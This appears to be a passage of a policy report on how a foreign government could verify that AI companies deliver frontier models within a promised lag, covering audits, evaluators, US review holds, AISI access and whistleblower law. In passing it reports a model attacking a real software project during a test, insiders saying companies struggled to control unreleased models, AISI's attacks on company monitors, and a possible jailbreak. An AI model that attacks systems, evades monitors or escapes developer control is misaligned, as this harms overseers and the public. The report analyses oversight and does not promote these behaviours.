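The companies have also made a promise to the US government about outside audits. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

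Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord is voluntary, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, says it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could break its promise and dismiss its auditors without breaking the law.

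The Accord also leaves companies a lot of room to decide what counts as an audit. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible even though the access is much narrower than Altman had promised. An American government that gave a lag guarantee on behalf of these companies couldn't use the Accord to make them open their records. The Accord does leave room for Congress to turn the pledges into law, and a recipient would want that law to exist before it gave up its own AI programme.

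### A certificate for the recipient

The recipient needs to know only when the provider first used the model that is now due and whether the model it has received is as good. An evaluator could certify these two facts and keep everything else confidential.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes close to this by proposing that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims made by a developer. Apollo has safety claims in mind, such as that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls. The claim that a model is as good as the best one the developer was using 180 days ago is simpler to test.

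The procedure could have four steps:

1. When the company's staff start using a model that beats the best one the recipient has, the evaluator records the date. The company stores a copy of the model.
2. When the lag period ends, the company supplies the recipient with that model or another one.
3. The evaluator runs the agreed tests on the stored copy and on the supplied model.
4. The evaluator sends the recipient a certificate with the date of first use and one of three answers: "met", "not met" or "unable to certify".

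The evaluator should test the supplied model through the recipient's own connection. Otherwise it could miss restrictions like Fable 5's screening of certain requests.

The rule for "met" can be exact. Let *B*(*d*) be the best score that any model in internal use had reached by day *d*, let *S* be the supplied model's score on the same test, and let *L* be the promised lag. On day *t*, the provider has kept its promise if:

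*S* ≥ *B*(*t* − *L*)

In the specimen declaration above, Company A first used K7 on 14 May 2027, when it scored 103 and the company's best public model scored 100. Under a 180-day guarantee, the provider must supply a model scoring at least 103 by 10 November. If it supplies the public model, the answer is "not met". Further training raised K7's score to 106 on 9 August, so the required score rises to 106 on 5 February 2028. If K8 scored 111 on its first day of use, the required score rises to 111 on 28 February. Under this formula, each later improvement has its own 180-day lag.

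If the parties use several tests, the same rule applies to each. The provider might then have to supply two models, one best at science and another best at coding. The parties would also need to agree on a small margin of error, because a model's score can vary slightly between runs.

The recipient would learn nothing about K8 until 28 February. With the specimen declaration, it would have known within seven days of first use, about 173 days before the model was due. The later notice would make it harder for the recipient to plan ahead, but the provider would give up much less secrecy, which might make it more willing to accept a short lag. The certificate also greatly weakens the argument that spies could learn about new models from the recipient's ministry, since the ministry wouldn't know about them yet.

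The evaluator should send a certificate every month, including months when nothing is due, stating that the recipient's current model still meets the promise. If the evaluator wrote only when the company told it about a new model, the recipient could not tell from its silence whether the company had no new model or was concealing one.

A provider in breach might be tempted to withhold a few records so that the evaluator would have to report "unable to certify". The contract could give the provider two weeks to supply what the evaluator asked for and treat the promise as broken if it doesn't.

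The current agreements would hinder such a certificate. OpenAI's terms stop Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, and the terms of METR's November assessment would have let Anthropic redact the date. Any delay in publication would also add to the hidden period. The parties would have to exempt the certificate from redaction and delay. Companies could reasonably agree to this because they would know the exact wording in advance. They can also refer to a model without identifying it, as Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does with "Model 2".

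If a recipient disputed a finding that the provider had met its promise, the evaluator could show its working papers to an arbitrator under seal. OpenAI has accepted a similar arrangement by letting Transluce give its unredacted findings to the foundation's safety committee, though a recipient would want an arbitrator with no connection to the company.

### Is the evaluator independent?

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR refuses payment, which helps it meet the second condition, but it still relies on Anthropic for access.

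Critics think the personal connections are too close. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to recuse itself. Amodei's comparison with banking is also weak because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

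METR's record of published criticism is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. But its criticisms have mostly caused Anthropic only some embarrassment. A finding of "not met" would oblige the company to hand over its most valuable product, so the evaluator would face much more pressure.

A lag guarantee also creates a conflict that these critics don't discuss. METR and Apollo exist to reduce the risks of AI. If their staff thought a secret model was too dangerous to share with another government, they would still have to certify that the company was in breach for failing to share it. Most would probably report honestly, but a recipient might prefer an ordinary auditing firm, with technical help from a safety organisation, because the firm would have fewer opinions about whether the recipient should get the model.

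### Can the evaluator see every model?

The evaluator can certify that the supplied model matches the company's best one only if the evaluator knows about all of the company's models. Employee-like access may not be enough, because many employees don't know about every model. If a company kept a model within a small testing group, an evaluator with an ordinary engineer's access might never come across it.

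OpenAI's arrangement is worse in this respect. METR will study one large training run, and a better model could come from another. Apollo and Transluce will see models they have agreed on with OpenAI. These limits make sense for a short study of a particular risk, but under them an evaluator could truthfully certify that a supplied model was better than any other it had seen while OpenAI was using a better one internally.

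METR had somewhat broader access in an earlier exercise, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, whether or not a release was near. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. A participant that was secretly using a model like Mythos Preview in those weeks would have had to either show METR the model or mislead METR. But the companies identified their own best models and approved what METR could disclose.

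To look for a model that the company hasn't mentioned, the evaluator would need records the company can't easily do without. The most useful are probably the logs of which models ran on which computers. If a tenth of the company's computing went to a model that isn't on the list, the evaluator could ask what it was. The evaluator would also need to interview staff it chooses, without a manager in the room. A restriction like Apollo's on using what employees say would be tolerable for a public report, but here the evaluator should at least be free to answer "unable to certify" based on an interview.

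The work seems manageable. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to answer a much vaguer question about the speed of research. Checking dates and running agreed tests every month might occupy a team of similar size at each company, though searching for undeclared models could take more. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would matter a great deal here because the recipient could rerun them on the model it received.

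### Who should appoint and pay?

Nobody has settled how to fund embedded evaluators. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. It also says that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

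It would be a bad idea for the provider alone to pay the evaluator of a lag guarantee, since an evaluator that wanted its contract renewed would have a reason to report that the guarantee had been met. Having only the recipient pay would create the opposite bias and make the provider more suspicious of the evaluator. The two sides could pay equal shares into a fund for a fixed term of several years, so that neither could punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the budget.

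Choosing the evaluator is harder, because the company has a legitimate interest in who enters its offices. OpenAI reviews and approves each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. If the company could reject people without limit, it could keep rejecting them until it got a compliant evaluator. One solution is for the company to clear perhaps five organisations for security and let the recipient choose among them. The recipient could then switch to another if it lost confidence in the first.

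The government that makes the promise could still interfere. An order like June's ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models would probably shut out any foreign evaluator the recipient had chosen. An American evaluator could keep working, but the government might forbid it to send the certificate abroad. The guarantee would therefore have to include a government promise to give the evaluator access and let it send the certificate to the recipient. If the access or the certificates stopped for more than a month, the recipient should be free to restart its own AI programme.

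## What Britain can see of unreleased American models

Britain probably has the best view of unreleased American models of any foreign government. It set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test leading models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release. But in September 2026 the White House cut off part of this access by asking two companies to wait.

### Access by consent

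Companies give AISI their models voluntarily. In its first two years it studied more than 30 advanced systems, testing their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology among other fields. Its published work includes pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both done with its American counterpart in late 2024, and of an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Some companies also let it see how they supervise their models. In July 2026 it described its attacks on the internal monitors that frontier companies use.

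AISI's rules on publication are less clear than its practice. Its reports appear to name only models that their developers had already announced. For example, it published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of Anthropic's announcement. British ministers may hear of a model some weeks before the public does, but a third country that relies on AISI's reports probably won't.

AISI learns from a pre-release test that a model exists and how good it is at certain tasks, but not necessarily when the company's staff began using it. A company that never plans to release a model has no obvious occasion to submit it.

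AISI would be well qualified to judge whether a recipient had received an equally good model, because it already measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In 2026 it found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both gaps are measured from the closed models' release, so they leave out any earlier internal use.

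AISI also found that a model's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power. A provider could therefore give a weaker model a larger computing budget until its score matched that of the model it had promised. The contract should require both models to be tested with the same budget.

### The testing agreements and the June directive

On 5 May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and had renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). The administration had promised in July 2025 to vet models for national security risks. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI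 to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) adds that Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed officials. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the announcement as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft on the same day. At that point, a company could easily work with both governments, and the two testing bodies had already worked together. In September 2025, the American standards agency NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements after tests that CAISI completed with AISI.

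Under a White House executive order of 2 June, companies voluntarily show certain models to the US government before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the order a "preview before the preview". A classified threshold determines which models it covers, so a recipient couldn't predict which deliveries the US government might want to delay.

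The order might also stop CAISI from publishing what it finds, although CAISI was expected to keep testing models, according to a Gizmodo report that drew on The Wall Street Journal.

Ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the directive that led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", so its wording covered AISI's British staff. Lutnick's department cited technologies essential to national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit. The department lifted the ban after 18 days, and in July AISI was testing Mythos 5.

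While the ban was still in force, officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes, including Project Glasswing. A White House official denied this, saying the government doesn't approve releases and companies take part voluntarily.

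### An unpublished rulebook

On 4 August the White House met AI companies to settle how it would review new models before release. The review covers only closed models, which stay under their developers' control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The US government did not publish its review framework, and the AI Now Institute wrote that only the participating companies would know the details.

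Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commenting jointly on a draft, asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. A/B testing gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. A company could therefore have people using a new version before the government has reviewed it.

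A larger gap is that the review applies to models a company intends to release, so a company might never have to submit a model it keeps for its own research. The American government could therefore be mistaken when it sincerely promises a recipient that no better model exists.

A column in Semafor made a reasonable case for secrecy, arguing that the process could be strategically valuable for cyber attack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) feared that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill to put frontier AI oversight under civilian leadership, wanted an agency whose work people could see and question. A foreign government has even less opportunity than Trahan to question the process.

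The length of a review matters a good deal to a recipient. Suppose a company submits a model for review *r* days after first using it, the review takes *v* days, and the company can't send the model abroad until the review ends. A lag guarantee of *L* days counted from first use is possible only if:

*r* + *v* ≤ *L*

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using it. If it had submitted the model for a 30-day review on the day of the announcement, it could have delivered it abroad 72 days after internal use began. An earlier version of the American plan would have had companies share models up to 90 days before launch, according to Srivastava. A 90-day review would have moved delivery to day 132. In either case, Anthropic could have kept a promise to deliver within 180 days but would have broken a promise to deliver within 30.

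A company could avoid some of the delay by submitting the model sooner. But if the review takes 90 days, no company can promise a 30-day lag without an exemption from the US government.

### The September request

On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, credits them with the story and adds that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also been involved in limiting GPT-5.6.

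A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI. When it announced the model, Anthropic limited it to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

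In *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, Koopman (2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute hadn't received Anthropic's latest model but said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. His statement is compatible with the official's account if American agencies had tested Astra first.

It makes sense to fix American systems first when a new model is unusually good at finding their flaws. AISI also had work to do on its own security. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's July test, and in October AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. But British testers had helped American companies fix flaws only a year earlier, so keeping them out probably weakened American security somewhat.

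On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had lifted the hold. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

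The public learned of both the request and its reversal from newspapers. AISI knew it was missing a test of Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had announced the model. If Anthropic had kept the model secret and Washington had asked it not to tell Britain, AISI would not have known there was a model to test.

### The December report

On 1 December, AISI published results for two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike the network that Mythos Preview took over in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its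 runs. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

OpenAI let AISI test both models with their cyber safeguards off. A recipient would want its evaluator to have the same access, because tests with the safeguards on can't measure the capability available to the provider's own staff.

The report is less useful for detecting hidden models. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra by 8 September, so these results came out at least 12 weeks after its release. AISI says it expects to test other companies' frontier models later. The report therefore doesn't show whether the October reversal gave AISI access to Anthropic's latest models, or whether OpenAI had a better unreleased model.

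### Why a company's promise is not enough

Anthropic could have signed a lag guarantee with Britain in good faith and still been unable to keep it in June. A well-drafted contract would excuse a company that was obeying a legal order. But the September hold was a request, which a company may have good commercial reasons to accept. RUSI points out that early access can help a company win government contracts, and that a company has little leverage to refuse when Washington has just named it a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic.

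The contract should therefore excuse only delays that a formal, written order requires. A company that received an informal request would then have a reason to ask for a formal one, which the recipient could see and the company could challenge. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services in Europe. A recipient could ask for a similar promise, though a lawsuit would probably take longer than the June ban lasted.

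The contract also needs a yearly limit on how long the government can interrupt access. If a recipient could leave the agreement only after a continuous month without access, neither of this year's interruptions would have been long enough. The June ban lasted 18 days, and 17 days passed between the first report of the September request and the report of its reversal. Together, they would have exceeded a limit of 30 days in any one year, covering both delivery and testing. Without a yearly total, a government could keep interrupting access for three weeks at a time and the recipient could never leave.

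European law gives the EU a firmer right to examine models than Britain has. The EU's AI Office can demand information and access for its own evaluations, and can appoint independent experts to carry them out. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American order's classified threshold, but reports that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The EU could fine a company that refused, but it couldn't stop the US government from forbidding the company to comply.

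The allies' main complaint is that they can lose access to a model overnight and have no say in the rules. RUSI expects the restrictions to push them towards building their own models or using open-weight ones. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. A lag guarantee is meant to make such projects unnecessary, but each interruption makes it harder to persuade allies to accept one.

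Only a promise from the American government would deal with this complaint. Britain may seek one through the G20, which it chairs in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an agreement that year to keep AI working for humanity's benefit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Butcher notes that Trump has argued American developers should largely police themselves. Even an administration that agreed could change its mind, as this one did twice within three weeks in 2026. A treaty or statute would therefore protect a recipient better than a public statement would.

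### Capabilities too sensitive to declare

Some capabilities may stay secret even if the government signs. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, which protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets.

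On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

A lag guarantee can treat a model differently from what the provider finds with it. The recipient was promised only the model, so it has no claim to a list of broken ciphers. But a model that can find such weaknesses is probably also very good at mathematics and programming, and the recipient does have a claim to that model. The provider could deliver it with cryptography blocked, which would give the recipient less than the provider's own staff have, or withhold the whole model, which could deny the recipient all its other abilities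 because one is sensitive.

Even a vague declaration that a model had made progress against a widely used cipher could help spies. But the recipient's banks and ministries may rely on the same cipher, and they would have to trust two foreign companies' assurance that there was no immediate threat.

Secrecy may not protect anyone for long. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. This is a good reason to put a time limit on any exemption.

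The parties could let the provider's government remove a narrow subject from the declared test scores, but never the model's existence or its date of first use. The specimen declaration above would then need one more item:

9. At its government's written request, the company has left one subject out of the scores in this declaration. The request expires on 31 December 2027 unless the government renews it.

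The government should have to name the subject to an arbitrator under seal. Otherwise it could define "one subject" as computer science.

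## What insiders have revealed and how the law protects them

If a company and its government both keep quiet about a model, the recipient may hear of it only from people who work with it. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to a journalist for *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, because the companies had struggled to control them in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

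An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed that stronger models existed.

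### What the Axios report tells a recipient

The report, which Axios published on 24 November, is good evidence that both companies had hidden models. In the published mathematics, Anthropic's mathematician had credited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to "Claude", which could have meant a model on general sale, but Mills attributes it to an unreleased "research" version.

The report is much weaker evidence of how far ahead the models were. "Far more powerful" could mean six months of progress or two years. Mills gives no model names or test scores, and doesn't say which public models her sources were comparing them to. A recipient that demanded "the model in the Axios report" could not tell whether it had received it.

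The report also doesn't give the date when staff began using the models. The recipient knows only that the models existed by 24 November. Under a 180-day guarantee counted from first use, access to them was therefore due by 23 May 2027 at the latest. If staff had been using one of them since July, access to that model was due in January.

Mills also reports a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people favour letting outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. If a guarantee measures the lag from public release, the recipient would never have a claim to a model kept internal.

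These insiders might not help a recipient. They spoke up because they feared the models were too dangerous to release, and an employee with that fear has little reason to complain that a foreign government hasn't received one. Someone who reported a late delivery would probably need a different motive, such as a belief that promises should be kept, a grievance against the company, or money.

### The price of speaking

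In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

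Insiders who speak publicly can influence lawmakers. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety was a main reason senators from both parties began negotiating an AI safety bill, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Fear of reprisal makes more difference to a recipient than it may seem to, because many employees can know about the same model. Suppose *n* employees know that a model is overdue, and each has an independent probability *p* of reporting it within a year. Then:

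chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of revealing a breach, the recipient has a 63% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each employee's chance to 0.1%, the recipient's chance falls to about 10%. The company can also reduce *n*, the number of people who know. With only 10 people and a 1% chance each, the recipient's chance is again about 10%.

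A company that let only 10 people use a model used to get much less work from it than if everyone could use it. That gap is shrinking, because 10 people can now direct thousands of AI agents. A company that wanted the model mainly for AI research could perhaps get much of the benefit while telling very few staff.

### Who may report what, and to whom

The table compares the main legal routes for someone at an American or European AI company.

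| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's safety and reporting rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
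| California, general law | All employees, but not contractors | Violations of law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or an American public body |
| European Union | Anyone who learned of the matter through work, but protection from reprisals requires a working relationship under EU law | Violations of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in some cases |
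| Proposed federal law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law related to AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | The attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or a manager |

California has the most detailed rules in force. Under its labour code, as reproduced by FindLaw, an employee who sues need only show that their report contributed to the company's retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who has made a report, and tell their directors about reports every quarter.

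It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, finds that the definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only part of the safety team. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but the legislature removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis. LawAI also points out that the state's fine for reprisals is at most $10,000 per violation, which wouldn't deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

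The main problem for a recipient is that providing a model late is neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation of SB 53. If the hidden model was dangerous, an employee might still have something to report. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the employee could report that the company had misled the state about that risk in a quarterly filing. This argument would not work for a harmless model.

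The employee's report would also stay within the United States. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the authorities may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. That could help if the federal government had made the promise and didn't know the company was making it untrue. The recipient would see only the attorney general's annual report, which begins in 2027 and summarises employees' reports in anonymised, combined form.

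New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who took safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March amendments removed these protections. Insiders there must now rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is better than California's in some ways. LawAI notes that it covers contractors and protects warnings of significant harm to even one person.

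### The European channel

The EU's AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025 for people who work with AI providers. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. The inbox would help with a report about a hidden model, because an investigator would almost certainly need to ask how the employee knew the model's date.

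Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly protected people who report violations of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive that it covers employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, provided that EU law governs their working relationship, so someone in San Francisco with an EU contract would qualify. If the authorities don't respond within three months, a whistleblower may be able to go public without losing protection.

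Late access to a model doesn't violate the AI Act either, but hiding the model could. A company that trains a model above the EU's computing threshold must notify the Commission, if the Act applies to that model. An engineer who reported a missing notification would reveal that the model existed, and the Commission could then ask the company for details. But Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive protects reports of risks that arise solely from internal deployment, so the engineer would be safer reporting the missing notification than reporting such risks.

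### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). An employee who won a case under the bill could get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation. Companies couldn't use confidentiality agreements to remove these rights.

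In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate failed to bring its version to the floor, and by 18 September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, according to the watchdog POGO. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass, alone or as part of another law, before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

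Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026) support the bill but find several gaps. The bill protects only reports of federal violations, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections. It doesn't protect people who go to the press, even when official channels have failed. They also object that an employee must show both that a danger existed and that the company failed to respond appropriately, because the company could cite almost any response as a defence.

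For a lag guarantee, the bill's most important gap is that it probably doesn't cover outside evaluators. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic is METR's employee, and METR may have no paid contract with Anthropic, so the bill's current definition would probably not protect that researcher for revealing something about the company. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. An evaluator who certifies a lag guarantee would need this protection too, especially if the company could end the evaluator's access in response to an unfavorable certificate.

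### Telling a foreign government

Suppose an engineer at an American company tells a foreign ministry that staff have been using a secret model since March and that the 180 days have run out. The engineer would probably have no protection from dismissal and might face criminal charges.

None of the American routes in the table explicitly allows reports to a foreign government or a treaty body. California's general law protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency", and a lawyer could argue that this includes a foreign ministry. The engineer would still need to report a violation of law. Failing to deliver a model on time is a breach of contract, or of a promise between states, unless a statute also makes it illegal.

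The criminal risk comes mainly from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which provides for up to 15 years in prison for someone who takes or passes on a trade secret without authorisation, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A company would argue that the existence of its best model is a trade secret. An engineer who gave only a date would have a better defence than one who also gave test results, but few people would want to risk a trial by relying on that difference. If the American government had commissioned the model or classified its test results, the older Espionage Act, which covers national defence information, might also apply.

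A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a US federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to foreign officials.

The EU's channel is open to people outside Europe, so the same engineer could use it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders, warns in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that a California-based employee would get no EU protection from reprisals. The channel pays no reward, but it makes strong promises of confidentiality, and only three staff receive the reports. Even an employee with an EU contract may reveal trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. The directive also excludes some national security matters, and it wouldn't bind an American prosecutor.

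American financial law may offer a better route. AIWI notes that insiders might get protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, if their information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a false statement to investors that it was honouring a valuable lag guarantee might qualify. The SEC also pays rewards. But it would act to protect shareholders, so the breach would have to be expensive enough to matter to them.

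### A price guarantee that outsiders helped to enforce

Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for poor and disabled people, has a similarly structured guarantee. Drug manufacturers must give it the benefit of the best price they offer other customers for a brand-name drug, but Medicaid can't see those prices directly. Each manufacturer reports its best price to the government in confidence and pays a rebate based on it.

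Let *A* be the average price that a manufacturer gets for one unit of a drug sold through retail pharmacies, and *B* the best price. From 2001 to 2006, the basic rebate on each unit was:

rebate = the larger of 0.151 × *A* and *A* − *B*

Congress raised the percentage from 15.1 to 23.1 in 2010. Manufacturers also owe an additional rebate if they raise a price faster than inflation.

Suppose a drug has an average price of $100. If the manufacturer reports a best price of $90, the difference is only $10, so Medicaid gets the minimum rebate of $15.10. But if the manufacturer also sells the drug to some hospitals for $20, it owes Medicaid $80. Leaving out the hospital discount saves the manufacturer $64.90 on every unit Medicaid pays for.

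The best price resembles the internal frontier in a lag guarantee. In both cases, a company promises an outsider something based on the best it gives anyone, and the company itself reports what that best is. The company can break the promise by leaving one item out of an otherwise accurate report.

The American government accused the drug company Wyeth of doing this with two forms of Protonix, a treatment for acid reflux. According to the Department of Justice's *Wyeth and Pfizer Agree to Pay $784.6 Million to Resolve Lawsuit*, Wyeth gave thousands of hospitals deep discounts on the oral and intravenous versions if they made both available. Patients who started on the oral drug in hospital were likely to keep taking it at home, where Medicaid and other payers paid nearly full price. The government alleged that Wyeth hid the discounts and so avoided hundreds of millions of dollars in rebates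 between 2001 and 2006.

Wyeth and Pfizer, which had bought Wyeth in 2009, settled in 2016 and did not deny the allegations. The federal government's share of the settlement was $413,248,820, and the states' Medicaid programmes' share was $371,351,180. The two people who had brought the allegations received $98,058,190 of the total, or about an eighth.

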